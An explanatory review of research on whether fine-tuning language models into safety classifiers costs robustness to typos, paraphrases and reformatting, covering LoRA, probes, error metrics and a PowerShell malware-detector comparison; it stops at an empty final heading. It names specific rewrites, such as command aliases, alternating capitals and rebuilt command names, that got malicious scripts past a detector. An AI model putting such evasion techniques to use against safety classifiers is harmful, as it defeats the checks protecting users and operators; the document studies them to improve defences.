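# Does Fine-Tuning a Safety Classifier Discard the Base Model's Robustness to Perturbed Text?

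## What is a safety classifier, and what would count as losing robustness?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' prompts, the chatbot's replies, or both, and the surrounding software blocks each message or lets it through based on its label. Many of these classifiers started out as general language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. Developers fine-tune such a model, called the base model, by training it further on a much smaller collection of texts that annotators have labelled safe or unsafe. People often call the resulting classifier a guard model or a guardrail.

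The text used to pretrain the base model contains typing errors, slang, odd capitals and many ways of wording the same request. The labelled examples used for fine-tuning may contain few of these, so the model may learn to classify tidy text but lose some of its skill with untidy text. Experiments can test whether this happens, but only once "losing robustness" is defined, because the same model can lose robustness in one sense and gain it in another.

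### Building a classifier from a language model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for turning a language model into a safety classifier. Researchers at Meta started with Llama2-7b, a language model with about seven billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They fine-tuned it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by an in-house team. Fine-tuning took 500 steps, or about one pass through the data. Each input to the classifier contains a safety policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. The output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, the unit in which a language model processes text, so the probability of the first token also serves as a score. Training sets have stayed fairly small since. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*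 (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used open guard models were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples.

Someone building a safety classifier has to decide where the label comes from and which weights training may change. The simplest option is to leave all the weights unchanged and give a sufficiently capable model a prompt that states the policy and asks for a one-word verdict. The prompt can also include a few labelled examples. Inan and colleagues used two to four per category to adapt Llama Guard to a new policy.

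A classification head is a small new layer on top of a language model. The model turns a text into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The head instead turns the hidden state into two scores, one for safe and one for unsafe, and the higher score determines the label. The head starts with random values, so it has to be trained, either alone or together with the model.

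A classifier that generates its verdict as text needs no new layer. It keeps the model's original output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the correct verdict word. Llama Guard works this way, as does the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose generated label combines the verdict with a policy category. Alderete and colleagues point out that a network with a classification head need only make safe and unsafe texts separable, while training a generated verdict has to shift probability across a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens onto the right word.

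Either kind of output can go with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the network, or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. In place of W, the layer then computes with

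W + s·BA

where s is a fixed scale. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, with α a constant. Alderete and colleagues use α/√r, which keeps the training signal from shrinking as the rank grows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 16, W holds 1,048,576 numbers, and B and A together hold 32,768, about 3% as many. In the 400-million-weight models of that study, LoRA trains 8.1 million weights and full fine-tuning 396 million.

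B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. Anyone who has kept A and B can subtract the update afterwards to recover the base model. A LoRA classifier may still lose the base model's robustness, because it runs on the sum of the base weights and the update, and the update acts on every input, including misspelled ones.

A probe is a small separate classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as input without changing the network. The simplest probe in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is a logistic regression on the last token's activations at a single layer. For a model with seven billion weights, this probe has 3,584 weights. A chatbot computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives about 377,000 arithmetic operations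 per token for a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A head trained on a frozen network is nearly the same as a probe on its last layer.

| Method | Weights that training changes | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | A generated word, or the scores of the two label words |
| Head on a frozen network | The head | The head's two scores |
| LoRA | A and B, plus the head if there is one | A head or a generated word |
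| Full fine-tuning | All of them | A head or a generated word |
| Probe | The probe's own | The probe's score |

### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation changes a text's form but not its meaning, so the correct label stays the same. The text before the change is called the clean input. The most local perturbations change characters, through typing errors, replaced letters, inserted symbols, or typing with the keyboard set to the wrong language. Changes to case and spacing keep the same letters in the same order. A paraphrase expresses the same message in different words. Translation puts the message in another language, while transliteration writes the same language in another script.

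These kinds of perturbation affect the model in different ways. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, and a typo or a run of capitals can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Alderete and colleagues grouped extra newlines, collapsed spaces and added quotation marks as mere repackaging, but tested uppercase text separately because capitals tokenise differently and read as shouting. They checked ten uppercased prompts by hand, and all ten kept their label. A paraphrase is made of ordinary tokens, and it tests whether the classifier responds to the request itself or to its usual wording. For translation, the result also depends heavily on how much of the other language the base model's pretraining data contained.

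For paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, formally require a classifier to give the original text and every meaning-preserving paraphrase of it the same label. Their label flip rate is the share of originals for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label. In their opening example, a guard model gives a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and only 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." With the threshold at 0.5, the second refusal counts as unsafe. Both sentences are harmless and deserve the same label, but only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe, so a strict reader could deny that they mean the same thing.

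We can never be fully sure that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to judge which paraphrases did. Its precision was above 90% on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, so some of the pairs it accepted may still have differed in meaning. Trying more paraphrases per text can only raise the flip rate, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. The flip rate also measures only consistency, so a classifier that is consistently wrong can still have a low one.

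Text on a topic that the training data did not cover is out-of-distribution even if it is typed cleanly, but this is a different problem from changes in surface form. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tests a small guard model for Russian and English on each separately. One test set applies eight changes of surface form to the same requests. Another includes topics, such as military conflict and copyright infringement, for which the training data had no dedicated class. The paper also distinguishes changes of surface form from jailbreaks, which recast a harmful request through role-play, persuasion or a hypothetical scenario.

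The term also excludes optimised attacks. Oblakov and colleagues fixed all their transformations without access to the model's gradients, which show which small changes would move its output most. An attacker with that access can search for the exact wording that a particular model gets wrong. This search targets the worst case, whereas fixed perturbations are used to estimate how often ordinary variation in form causes an error. The search is also a poor way to compare a classifier with its base model, because inputs optimised against one will tend to cause more errors in that one.

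### Counting the errors

A classifier's miss rate is the share of unsafe inputs that it labels safe, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that it labels unsafe. Most classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold, and moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

Plain accuracy hides this trade-off. Only 7.3% of the real user prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, so Alderete and colleagues observe that a model that labels every prompt "safe" is right 92.7% of the time. They therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on unsafe inputs and its accuracy on safe inputs. The model that always answers "safe" scores 50% on this measure.

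ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe input scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A study that reports only ROC-AUC can miss a loss of robustness, because the metric depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose typos lower every text's danger score by the same amount. The perturbed texts keep their order, so their ROC-AUC does not change, but more unsafe texts fall below the operator's fixed threshold.

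### Three meanings of lost robustness

In an invented example, a suitably prompted base model catches 80% of clean unsafe inputs and 76% of the same inputs after perturbation. Fine-tuning raises these figures to 95% and 82%. Has the model lost robustness?

The tuned model shows no *absolute loss*, which would mean doing worse on perturbed text than its base. It catches 82% of perturbed text, up from 76% for the base. It does show a *wider gap*, because its catch rate falls 13 points from clean to perturbed text, compared with 4 points for the base. It also shows a *missing gain*, because fine-tuning added 15 points on clean text but only 6 on perturbed text.

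A wider gap and a missing gain rest on the same arithmetic. Write c for the share caught on clean text and p for the share caught on perturbed text. The gap widens when

c(tuned) − p(tuned) > c(base) − p(base)

and moving two terms across gives

c(tuned) − c(base) > p(tuned) − p(base)

which states that clean text gained more. What separates the two descriptions is the fate of p itself. The gap would also have widened if the tuned model had ended at 95% and 70%, and in that case fine-tuning would have destroyed something. "Missing gain" is the right name only where performance on perturbed text holds steady or rises, and merely lags behind. Absolute loss, for its part, does not require a wider gap. A botched fine-tune that ends at 70% and 68% has a gap of 2 points and is worse all round.

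Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in models that label photographs, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on both tests, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. Comparing the models only on the shifted test would confound robustness with accuracy on the standard test.

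Taori and colleagues address this problem with two measures. *Relative robustness* is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus that of the same model without the intervention under study, so a negative value means the intervention lowered accuracy on that test. *Effective robustness* is accuracy on the shifted test beyond what the model's clean accuracy would predict, based on a trend line they fitted to 78 ordinary image models. A study of one classifier and one base model has no such line, so it cannot show whether a fall of 13 points is unusual for a classifier that catches 95% of clean inputs.

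Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. An operator choosing between the prompted base model and the tuned one should look for absolute loss, and on these figures would choose the tuned model. The gap matters to someone who sees 95% on a clean test and expects the same in service, because it measures the shortfall. It also matters to adversaries, because perturbing the text raises the base model's miss rate from 20% to 24% but more than triples the tuned model's, from 5% to 18%. However, the claim that fine-tuning *discards* robustness is a claim of absolute loss, and a wider gap does not prove it.

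Counting only unsafe inputs, as the example has so far, is not enough, because a classifier that flags everything would catch 100% of them, clean or perturbed, and show no gap. This problem occurs in real test sets. Every request in one test set used by Oblakov and colleagues is an attack, and they point out that an always-unsafe classifier would get a perfect score on it. The opposite bias can also make a model look more robust than it is. Pinneri and Louizos found that one of their training variants had a very low flip rate, apparently because it pushed all scores towards "safe".

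Adding invented false alarm rates to the example shows how much can turn on them.

| Classifier | Unsafe inputs caught, clean / perturbed | False alarms, clean / perturbed | Balanced accuracy, clean / perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% / 76% | 5% / 6% | 87.5% / 85% |
| Tuned model | 95% / 82% | 5% / 20% | 95% / 81% |
| Flags everything | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% |

The tuned model still catches more perturbed unsafe inputs than the base, but partly because it now flags odd-looking text as unsafe. Its balanced accuracy on perturbed text is now 4 points below the base's, so what was a missing gain has become an absolute loss. A jump in false alarms of this size is plausible, since the guard model of Oblakov and colleagues raised false alarms on 1.6% of clean safe requests and on 26.2% of safe requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

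### What a fair comparison would need

The ideal test compares a classifier with its parent, the checkpoint (saved set of weights) from which fine-tuning began. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 comes from Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard from Mistral-7B-v0.3, and Aegis-Guard from the original Llama Guard, which was already a safety classifier. Comparing Aegis-Guard with its parent would measure only the second round of safety training, while comparing it with Llama 2, the parent of Llama Guard, would measure both rounds together. A larger model from the same family is not the parent, and neither is a chat version that had further training of its own.

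Both models should also get the same prompt. Oblakov and colleagues prompted Qwen3-0.6B, the parent of their classifier, to act as a guard without any training. It missed 87% of harmful requests on an English test set and 93% on a Russian set that mixed clean and perturbed requests. The tuned model missed 21% and 11%, respectively. Oblakov and colleagues say this comparison does not isolate the effect of training, since the prompt and the scoring set-up changed along with the weights.

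Thresholds need matching too, or the model that flags inputs more readily will seem to catch more. This is usually done by choosing a false alarm rate and setting each model's threshold to meet it. In one set of tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, the classifiers all refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Here it makes sense to set each threshold once, on clean safe inputs, and keep it fixed, since in deployment nobody marks the messages that contain typos. The test should then perturb both safe and unsafe inputs.

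A careful study would also repeat the fine-tuning several times, because a single run could easily hide a modest effect or show one that isn't real. When Alderete and colleagues trained one LoRA classifier 15 times and changed only the random seed, its balanced accuracy on clean text ranged from 77.7% to 84.6%.

Even then, a raw base model is hard to measure on its own, because it continues text rather than classifying it. Someone has to prompt it or attach a head or a probe, and the experiment then measures the base model together with that readout. A poor readout can make the base model look robust only because it has no accuracy to lose. For example, the untrained 400-million-weight models that Alderete and colleagues scored through two label words were at chance on clean text. A probe gets closer to what the network has encoded, and Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models. But a probe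 also learns from labelled examples. If those examples were all clean and the probe fails on misspelled text, the fault may lie in the probe's few thousand weights, and the base model's activations may still separate safe text from unsafe text.

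## How well do pretrained models handle misspelled and reworded text before any classifier is trained?

Fine-tuning can only discard robustness that the base model already had, and language models do acquire some in pretraining. Recent models typically lose a few points of accuracy on ordinary tests when a tenth of the words contain typos, and most lose less than that when the text is paraphrased. Small models, which developers often use to build safety classifiers, tend to lose more than large ones.

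### Where the robustness could come from

In pretraining text, common misspellings appear in the same contexts as the correct words, so training a model to predict that text rewards it for treating the two alike. Context also helps with misspellings that never occurred in pretraining. For example, in "a youneg swan", the other words leave few candidates for what "youneg" could mean.

Tokenisation makes misspelled words harder for a pretrained model to recognise. The tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". Neither piece relates to age, so the network has to recover the word from the combination. A classifier fine-tuned from a language model inherits its tokeniser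 and so has the same problem. Models that process single characters avoid it.

Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. The two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly, and the 27-billion version answered 95%. They also looked for neurons that were more active on typos than on clean text, including clean text split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the top 0.5% of these neurons lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on typos and from 100% to 84% on clean text. Switching off as many random neurons made no real difference to its accuracy on typos. Models seem to use some of the same neurons for typos and ordinary text, so training that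 alters how they handle one could easily alter how they handle the other.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, isolated the effect of tokenisation by leaving the text of some school maths problems unchanged but feeding each character to the model as its own token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Oblakov and colleagues built their Russian and English guard model from Qwen3-0.6B, so it started with much less ability to handle text split this way than a large model has.

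Some evidence suggests that exposure during pretraining helps models handle typos, but it is mixed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates keyboard slips in 12 languages. Qwen3-4B handled these better than random edits, perhaps because pretraining text contains similar slips. The difference was statistically clear in reading comprehension and maths, but not in the study's one classification task. The Qwen results also differed between languages roughly as one would expect if exposure helps. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. But the Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian and nothing in Greek, which is hard to explain by the amount of training text alone.

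### What pretraining added, from BERT to current models

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known early evidence. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers used seven datasets, including film reviews, news and transcribed conversations, and tested models on text from a different source or topic than the text they were trained on. They compared early pretrained Transformers, such as Google's BERT, with older designs that counted words or combined ready-made word vectors. In a task that involved judging how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network lost over 35% of its performance on the different text, while the Transformer RoBERTa gained slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations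 and 82.3% on letters.

More diverse pretraining data appeared to help. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text. The amount of text can't fully explain robustness, because one set of the older, less robust word vectors was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Larger versions of the same model were no more robust.

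Hendrycks and colleagues tested changes of source, style and topic, so their study provides little evidence about typos. It is relevant to fine-tuning, though, because they fine-tuned each Transformer on a single narrow source and the advantage of pretraining remained. They did not measure how much of that advantage fine-tuning had removed.

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier work in which Transformers struggled with corrupted text and GPT-4 was the most resilient of the later models tested. Losses were smaller in newer tests, at least when the damage was moderate. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on seven French tasks with fixed answers, including rating reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Altering up to about 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall.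 Keyboard typos alone lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, more than missing apostrophes or accents did. Within each family, the larger models lost less accuracy.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses, partly because it counts the worst case. For each group of perturbations, it takes the largest drop in accuracy on each of six multiple-choice tests and averages the six drops. Changes to words, such as typos, split words and deleted function words, lowered accuracy by between 6.5 points (Claude Opus 4.5) and 9.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3. The two commercial models, both from 2025, lost this much despite their high accuracy on clean text. Extra spaces, newlines or quotation marks around the prompt lowered their accuracy by less than 2 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. Llama Guard 3 is built from Llama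 3.1 8B, which makes it a poor candidate for robustness to formatting.

Paraphrases did much less damage. The worst type of paraphrase lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models and by 5.7 points for GPT-5. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its rewriting may have standardised the language and made questions easier. An average score can also hide changes when some answers become correct and others become wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's score did not fall even on its worst type of paraphrase, yet its scores on the best and worst types were 3.2 points apart.

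Marking students' work is closer to safety classification, since the model judges a text by written criteria. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), paraphrasing the answers hardly affected a language model's marks, while typos and scanning errors made the marks less accurate. Replacing words with synonyms did the most harm, but some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a different mark may well have been correct for those answers.

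Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests. The tuned models did better on clean text, but with typos in 10% or 40% of words, they often lost at least as many points as the base models. This suggests that the tuned models have a wider gap between clean and misspelled text, rather than lower scores than the base models on misspelled text. Instruction tuning also uses far more varied data than a typical safety dataset, so narrow fine-tuning could have a different effect.

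Zhao and colleagues found classification fairly robust compared with maths, but they based this on a single task, XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.8% with typos in 10% of words and 43.2% with typos in 70%, so its lead over random guessing fell by more than half.

Models may also be able to score well on damaged XNLI text without understanding it. XNLI follows the design of MNLI, an English dataset. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI, which destroys the meaning. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still kept 72% of its lead over chance, and most of the prompted language models kept about half or more. On a similar dataset written to remove easy cues, RoBERTa kept 24%. Part of the accuracy on MNLI evidently comes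 from giveaway words such as negations. A safety dataset with its own giveaway words could likewise make a classifier look robust until a perturbation changes those words.

### Toxicity detectors under changing perturbations

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, perturbed the words that mattered most to the verdict, whereas ordinary benchmarks perturb words more or less at random. They applied nine kinds of change to equal numbers of toxic and harmless online comments. Five altered characters, two others masked or abbreviated words, and the last two put extra text in front. Because they changed the harmless comments in the same way, a detector could not succeed by flagging any text that looked odd. Average accuracy fell by 10.41 to 44.54 points across all nine detectors tested.

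| Detector | Type | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Commercial API | 87.37% | 64.73% | 22.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | Commercial API | 83.57% | 62.53% | 21.0 |
| ChatGPT | Prompted language model | 82.59% | 61.21% | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 | Prompted language model | 84.91% | 40.37% | 44.5 |
| ToxBERT | Fine-tuned classifier | 72.09% | 61.69% | 10.4 |
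| ToxRoBERTa | Fine-tuned classifier | 82.84% | 54.65% | 28.2 |
| Detoxify, original | Fine-tuned classifier | 89.46% | 62.75% | 26.7 |
| Detoxify, multilingual | Fine-tuned classifier | 87.09% | 63.88% | 23.2 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | Fine-tuned classifier | 85.83% | 57.93% | 27.9 |

These drops are larger than ordinary perturbed comments would cause, because Kang and colleagues kept a perturbed comment only if it fooled a detector, and otherwise perturbed it again. This selection can push a model's score below the 50% expected from guessing, which may be why Llama 3 did so badly. ToxBERT's score fell the least, but it started lowest and still lost almost half of its lead over chance. The table also doesn't show that fine-tuned classifiers are more fragile than prompted models. Their losses mostly fall between those of ChatGPT and Llama 3, and the table doesn't compare any detector with the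 base model it was fine-tuned from.

The study's training experiments give more evidence of how fine-tuning can remove robustness. A BERT classifier trained on comments with inserted characters scored 81.2% on new comments of that kind. A classifier trained on all nine perturbations one after another ended at 54.3% on inserted characters and about 92% on the last two kinds, for an average of 65.64%. Training on all nine together gave 86.35%, so the model could learn them all, but later rounds of successive training had overwritten what the earlier ones taught. Kang and colleagues' method, DynDetect, which mixes in stored examples from earlier rounds and penalises changes in the model's internal representation of them, reached 83.29% with successive training. The robustness lost here came from earlier fine-tuning, and robustness acquired from billions of words of pretraining could be harder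 to erase.

### Understanding the words and giving the right label

A model can mislabel perturbed text because it failed to recover the words, or because it recovered them and misjudged the message. Kang and colleagues' results show both patterns. When they repeated letters inside words, ChatGPT's accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 74.6%, while ToxRoBERTa's fell from 80.3% to 50.4%. When they put unrelated harmless words in front of an otherwise unchanged comment, ToxRoBERTa's accuracy fell by about 6 points and ChatGPT's fell from 88.6% to exactly 50%, the score for giving every comment the same label. That test damaged no words, so ChatGPT must have misjudged the comments.

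A model may also be able to repair noisy text but not do so unless prompted. When Zhuo and colleagues scattered noise characters through maths problems, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4%. Instructing the model to remove the noise before solving the problem raised accuracy to 66.0%, and giving it one worked example instead raised it to 78.8%. Without either, it wrote out a correct clean version in only 22% of its responses, and 93% of those responses reached the right answer. A guard model that has to produce "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token cannot write out a clean version first, so any repair has to happen inside the network.

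A model that repairs perturbed text well can still give the wrong safety verdict, because the verdict also depends on the policy and on where the model sets the boundary between safe and unsafe. Yu and colleagues found that correct answers turned wrong mostly where the model had originally scored them only slightly above the alternatives. By analogy, borderline prompts should be the first to change label. Yu and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities can get worse even when its accuracy barely changes. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B, but its log loss, which penalises confidence in wrong answers, rose more. Such shifts can matter as much as the answer itself for a classifier that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

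Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items with the nouns deleted, up from 52% on clean text. Its raw answers kept only 22% of its lead over chance. After the researchers subtracted each answer's average score, which removes a constant preference without using the correct labels, it kept 49%. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a bias towards one answer, and the scores still carried information that was missing from the raw answers. If typos bias a prompted base model in the same way, its answers will understate what it could contribute to a classifier, and fine-tuning could improve those answers without making the model any better at recovering damaged words.

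## Do fine-tuned safety classifiers miss more perturbed inputs than their base models?

Two studies ran a fine-tuned model and a close relative of its base model on the same perturbed texts. In both, the fine-tuned model missed more of the harmful texts overall, though the difference was large for some kinds of perturbation and absent for others. The less specialised model in both studies may have caught more partly because it flagged more texts in general. Neither study used the exact base model, and the few comparisons that do mostly test something other than typos and formatting.

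### A security model and a general one

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared two chat models as detectors of malicious PowerShell scripts. Administrators use PowerShell to automate work on computers, and attackers use it too, so commands that download a file or run a piece of text as code appear in both harmless and harmful scripts. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco, prompted each model for a verdict. One was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco built for cybersecurity work, and the other was Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture.

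The clean test used 74 pairs of scripts. Each pair had one malicious and one benign script containing the same suspicious commands. Foundation-Sec labelled all 148 scripts correctly, while Llama labelled 95.3% correctly and made seven errors. Fetterman attributes the difference to the benign scripts. If all seven errors were false alarms, Llama flagged about 9% of the benign scripts.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to change how commands looked but not what the scripts did. Each variant had to pass a syntax check or a manual review and keep the same web addresses, file paths and arguments. There were 44 direct rewrites, 46 variants that rebuilt a command or a string while the script ran, and 63 that changed only letter case, which PowerShell ignores in command names. Foundation-Sec missed 6, 4 and 9 of these, respectively, while Llama missed none of the 153.

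| Change to the script | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias in place of a command's full name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Indirect call to a method | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One way of rebuilding a command name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Alternating capitals in a full command name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Full command name in lower case | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed case in a short alias | 4 | 4 | 0 |
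| All other changes | 127 | 0 | 0 |

All 19 misses come from six techniques with 26 variants in total. Four to six variants per technique are too few to estimate how often real scripts would get past Foundation-Sec, and Fetterman treats the results as places to test further. The misses also aren't independent. If we count each technique once, Foundation-Sec did worse in all six where the models differed. If the models were equally fragile, a split this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because three of the six techniques are changes of case and so aren't independent of one another.

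Fetterman's selection of scripts also affects the numbers. The variants came only from malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had labelled correctly in their original form. Foundation-Sec therefore started with no misses, and the test leaves out any script that it missed at first but would have caught after a rewrite. This makes its gap between clean and perturbed text look wider than it would on unselected scripts. The selection doesn't explain why Llama did better on the variants, though, because removing scripts that Foundation-Sec had missed favours Foundation-Sec.

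The perfect score on clean scripts also calls for caution, because it may reflect how the pairs were chosen. For a larger set of 293 pairs, Fetterman kept only those with both scripts labelled correctly, but does not say whether the 74 pairs were filtered the same way. If Fetterman used Foundation-Sec's own classifications to filter them, the model's score on clean scripts had to be 100%.

The clean and perturbed results also come from different prompts. The clean scores used a prompt that asked the models to judge a script's overall purpose rather than its individual constructs, while the 19 misses came from a plainer prompt. Under the purpose prompt, Foundation-Sec caught all the alias variants it had missed under the plainer one, but its misses on 43 of the case variants rose from 5 to 12, and new misses appeared on other rewrites. Llama missed none under either prompt. Foundation-Sec's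 weights were the same under both prompts, so they must still have held enough information to recognise the aliased scripts, even though the model missed them under the plainer prompt.

### The evidence inside the networks

Fetterman also looked for the parts of each network that produce the verdict. Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms what the layer has gathered. Both add their output to a running state that passes from layer to layer. The malicious margin, the key quantity here, is the model's score for a malicious verdict minus its score for a benign one.

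In Foundation-Sec, four of the 32 attention heads in Layer 12 carried much of the evidence. Patching these heads (overwriting their activations with those from another script) cut the average margin on the 293 pairs from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed 87 verdicts. Fetterman presents patching as a test of whether these heads are enough to produce a malicious verdict. But in the reported results, patching weakened malicious verdicts, which is better evidence that the model depends on the heads. Disabling heads tests dependence more directly, and disabling a group of five in Layer 12 lowered the margin by an average of 2.17.

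Llama has a similar circuit, a small set of components that together drive the verdict. The same head in the network's first layer detected suspicious commands in 14 of the 18 Llama pairs that Fetterman examined, and Layer 12 again combined the evidence. But Llama's circuit is spread over more heads. Patching progressively broader sets of heads changed 11, 18 and then 36 of 74 verdicts in Llama, but about 25 in Foundation-Sec whichever set Fetterman used. Cybersecurity training seems to have concentrated an existing detector in fewer heads.

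When Foundation-Sec missed a rewritten script, the heads in Layer 12 still responded as they do to malicious scripts. However, the feed-forward blocks up to that point had added an opposing signal, and by the start of Layer 13 the running state favoured a benign verdict. On the same scripts, Llama's running state still favoured a malicious one. The two models share a tokeniser, so tokenisation alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that fine-tuning left the Layer 12 detector in place but changed how later computation used its output. Fetterman could not trace the reversal to any single feed-forward block, and the evidence comes from only a handful of missed variants.

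A further experiment tested how the suspicious commands, which Fetterman calls indicators, affected each model's verdict. It replaced the indicator's tokens with a neutral average over the whole vocabulary and measured the change in the malicious margin. A fall in the margin means the indicator was pushing the model towards a malicious verdict. Removing one common download command lowered Llama's margin by 1.60 but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, and Foundation-Sec's margin rose in 73.7% of the scripts. Foundation-Sec had apparently learned to use the command's full name as weak evidence that a script was benign, and to classify these scripts by their addresses, arguments and payload.

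Fetterman proposes this sign test as an easy way to get a warning before deployment, since it needs only clean scripts. It flagged the command whose alias Foundation-Sec missed four times out of four. But if the full name lowers suspicion, replacing it with an alias should raise suspicion, and the opposite happened. Fetterman argues that the alias also disrupted the evidence from the rest of the script, and that this effect was larger. The sign test cannot detect that disruption, and it gave no comparable warning about the other commands, which account for 15 of the 19 misses.

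Another proposed warning compares the two models' activations at the start of Layer 13. Fetterman trained a linear probe on Llama's activations to estimate how much each of the four Layer 12 heads contributed, and its estimates correlated with the measured contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.41 when the probe predicted how much Foundation-Sec depended on those heads for a given script. Fetterman therefore recommends averaging the probe's output over all scripts that use a given command to choose which commands to test first.

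### Did Llama recognise the scripts or just flag more?

Llama could also have caught every variant because it calls scripts malicious more readily. Its average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. Considering only the two possible verdicts, these margins are odds of roughly 3,500 to 1 and 43 to 1 in favor of malicious. A rewrite that lowered both margins by 5 would make Foundation-Sec miss an average malicious script but leave Llama's verdict unchanged. Llama's false alarms on clean scripts fit this explanation.

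Fetterman made variants only from malicious scripts, so we don't know whether Llama would also have flagged harmless scripts with odd capitals or rebuilt commands. The study also didn't adjust Foundation-Sec's threshold to match Llama's false alarm rate and then count the misses again. Some of the 19 misses might well disappear with that adjustment.

The pattern of misses is some evidence that the models differ in more than readiness. Foundation-Sec missed every variant under four techniques and none under most others, whereas we would expect a smaller margin alone to cause scattered misses on its least certain scripts. Its sign reversal before Layer 13 is further evidence, because Llama's running state kept its sign on the same scripts. But a signal can shrink a lot without changing sign, so comparing both models' margins before and after each rewrite would be more informative.

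### The two models are siblings

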